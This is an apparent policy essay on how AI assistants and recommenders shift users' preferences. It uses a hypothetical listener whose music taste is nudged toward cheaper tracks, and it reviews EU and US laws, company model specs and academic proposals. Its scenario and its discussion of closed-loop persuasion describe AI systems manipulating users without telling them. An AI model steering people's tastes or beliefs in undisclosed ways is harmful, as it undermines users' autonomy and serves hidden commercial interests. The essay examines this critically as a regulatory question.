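The Digital Fairness Act, if it becomes law, might better protect users who are manipulated without being significantly harmed. Article 10 would forbid online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to distort their economic behavior in some other material way. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this would apply to every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar existing rule covers only online platforms. Because the wording doesn't require significant harm, a company could in principle break the law by manipulating customers who are happy with the result.

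Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so Mara would make one every time she kept listening. But an order of songs may not be part of an interface in the intended sense, and someone would still have to show that the company manipulated her. Sibony and colleagues also think it is not yet clear how well the proposal would protect consumers in relation to AI agents.

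The proposal's rule on personalized advertising is much narrower. It would ban profile-based targeting when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses sensitive data such as health or religion. The Commission's impact assessment had favored a wider ban on advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports finding no such ban in the proposed article. The proposal would also let users turn off addictive features that encourage excessive spending, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

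Supporters of the proposal appeal to both justifications. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argued for strict rules because manipulative and addictive designs can undermine users' "autonomy and well-being". The Commission's main figure concerns welfare. The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of lost time. That total would not include Mara's year, because she does not regard the time as lost.

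The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to agree on the text. The rules would apply a year after it enters into force, and the Commission could then fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for the largest violations.

### Companion chatbots and free speech

Laws on companion chatbots deal with attachment more directly. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop companies from giving minors chatbots that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the rule would cover general chatbots as well as companions, and asks how a company can test for a harm that may appear only over time. A long audit comparing designs could test for it, but few parents would want their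 child in the group given the riskier design.

California, New York and Connecticut have companion-chatbot laws, which *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes as narrowing what chatbot companies can do. New York's law makes companies regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's requires a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue without waiting for a regulator, but only if a violation has injured them. The reminders support users' autonomy by giving them a relevant fact. The other requirements are mainly meant to prevent harm, as is the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law for other legislatures. A music assistant would probably not count as a companion, and Mara would struggle to prove an injury.

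Critics object that such laws restrict speech. Australia's government has proposed banning chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy", and the TechRadar article *Australian government proposes a ban on AI chatbots* reports that opponents call the plan "Orwellian" censorship. The objection can apply even if a chatbot has no right to speak, because the company that designs it may have one and users have an interest in what they can hear. Such a ban would deny an affectionate companion to an adult who wants one and understands that it is software.

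American courts would decide such disputes under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, but did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A playlist that a human editor puts together would therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that follows Mara's skips. It is unclear how a court would treat a playlist that follows her skips and also favors cheap tracks.

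Listeners' interests also support some limits. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, partly because consumers had an interest in the information. Mara has a similar interest in learning that cost affects her playlist. A rule requiring the company to tell her would still let it recommend whatever it likes. The free-speech objection is much stronger against a ban on persuading consenting adults or showing them affection. The objection to rules on undisclosed payments or training methods falls somewhere in between, because those rules apply whatever opinion or style of music the company promotes.

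### Companies' own rules

Companies can also limit their own systems. The October 2026 version of the OpenAI Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes human agency among its values. That value is broad enough to cover tastes, since people exercise agency in deciding what to pursue as well as what to believe. But it is too general for an engineer to tell whether a year of recommending slightly easier music would violate it.

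Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should protect users' epistemic autonomy, roughly their ability to reason for themselves and reach their own conclusions. This applies most naturally to beliefs, but another part of the constitution could also cover tastes. Under that part, influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. A company that kept quiet about Mara's drift because she might object would fail that test, even though it told her nothing false. Another standard in the constitution is whether users would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection. Mara would, so this standard has the same weakness as the "as judged by themselves" test.

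Documents like these mostly guide what a model does in conversation. The drift in Mara's case came from a system that ranked songs, and the people who decide what such a system maximizes may never consult these documents. The companies can also revise their rules whenever they like, so a republican would count the rules as evidence of good intentions and still want an outside check.

### Constraints on preference change

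Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits that engineers could build into a system. It would try to improve the user's well-being, as best it could estimate it, while obeying five constraints on how it changes her:

- Inner coherence: it should not create too much conflict among her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: she should not be too dissatisfied with the process when she looks back on it.
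- Bounded influence: it should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not add to the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Mara's assistant satisfies most of these constraints. Her new taste in music does not conflict with her other commitments, though it would if she were a saxophonist. Kanwal and Tran measure endorsement by the preferences she has at the end, so her approval can satisfy the endorsement constraint even if the assistant produced it. Epistemic integrity covers only factual errors, and she made none about the music.

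Bounded influence is the constraint most likely to protect her. Let π be the system's way of choosing actions and π₀ a baseline for comparison, such as a service that does not adapt. Her preferences at time *t* are θₜ, and *d* measures the distance between her expected preferences under the two:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The system must keep Δ(t) at or below a limit δ at every step, and the sum of Δ(t) over the whole period at or below a budget *B*. Suppose *d* is the difference in the percentage of background music Mara would choose, and the assistant widens it by 5 points a month. If δ is 20 points, the assistant breaks the limit in the fifth month, when the gap reaches 25. If *B* is 100, it exceeds the budget in the sixth month, because 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 + 30 = 105. The assistant would break both rules even if the drift were too slow for Mara to notice.

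Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. It would allow a sudden jump of 20 points but not a slow drift to 25. To limit speed, it would have to apply to the change in Δ from one step to the next. The formula as written is more useful for Mara, because her problem was change that accumulated gradually.

The larger difficulty is that the constraint measures how much a person changes but not how the change came about. It would stop an assistant from helping Mara to love vegetables, even at her own request, unless the engineers chose a baseline that allowed for it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the context. An educational program, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. They do not specify the baseline, the limits or the method of measuring preferences, and they acknowledge that these choices involve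 value judgments. They also think that requirements should increase with a system's influence, so a simple music app would not have to meet all of them. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that they have not tested on people or on a working system.

### Truth-seeking assistants

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that people who face ever more complicated choices without AI may become ineffective, and that people who let AI frame their choices may stop governing themselves. He thinks large-scale nudging by AI could become a kind of "soft totalitarianism", even if the nudgers mean well, and would give people fewer chances to learn from their own decisions. Markets, science and other decentralized institutions depend on that learning.

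His alternative is an assistant that, like a good philosophy tutor, raises the important questions without pushing the user toward its own answer. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, in which a person's judgment would stay the same whichever relevant questions she considered. In his example, a man in a hurry usually orders fish and vegetables, and would choose the same if he thought about it at length. A banner showing the most popular dishes makes him afraid of missing out, so he orders something he would not have chosen on reflection. This makes the decision less his own, even though the banner is accurate.

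Koralus's theory is mainly about judgments of what is true and what to do, so it covers Mara's decision to leave the assistant running but not her liking for the music. If the assistant had asked in March whether she wanted easier tracks, she might have said no. By December the same question would not change her choice, so she would be in equilibrium. The theory supports asking early, but it cannot show that anything is wrong with her taste once the change is complete.

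Koralus's suggestion that users should control their own assistants may matter more. An assistant that worked only for Mara would have no reason to save a music company money, although it could still drift in the same way by following her skips. But people would have to buy or maintain such assistants and answer their questions. Koralus accepts that too many questions lead to paralysis and wants the assistant to keep the burden low. Someone must then choose which questions to leave out, and that choice can also steer people. He also acknowledges that asking questions does not guarantee good faith. Nobody has yet shown how to verify that a commercial assistant is seeking the truth.

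### A ban on closed-loop persuasion

In a January essay, Rosenberg (2026), a virtual reality pioneer, called for a stricter rule. He is worried about assistants in glasses and earbuds that observe a person's reactions and adjust what they tell her until it persuades her. He would bar conversational agents from using such a feedback loop to talk people into any action, belief, decision or perspective that they did not explicitly ask for help with. Even with a request, he would allow it only for medical, health and educational purposes, case by case. He would also require assistants to disclose when they speak for a sponsor, though he would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising altogether.

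Rosenberg argues mainly from human agency, but he also expects assistants to sell people things they do not need. The evidence for the danger is mixed, since hidden political persuasion had very little effect over eight weeks, while the persuasive shopping chatbots had a large one. His rule would clearly have prohibited both. It would probably not have covered Mara, because nobody talked her into anything. But her assistant did form a loop around her, so a version of the rule that also covered tastes and recommendations could protect her.

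The restriction on what users may request is harder to defend. Suppose Mara wants an assistant to talk her into going to the opera and to keep answering her excuses until she buys a ticket. Her request is neither medical nor clearly educational, so Rosenberg would forbid the persuasion even though she asked for it. He could reply that people cannot foresee how persuasive such a system will become. That is a good reason to let them stop it at any time and to prohibit hidden sponsors, but a weaker reason to refuse an adult who knows what she is asking for. Autonomy better supports the part of his proposal that requires a request before persuasion begins, which would leave Mara free to use an assistant to change her own tastes.
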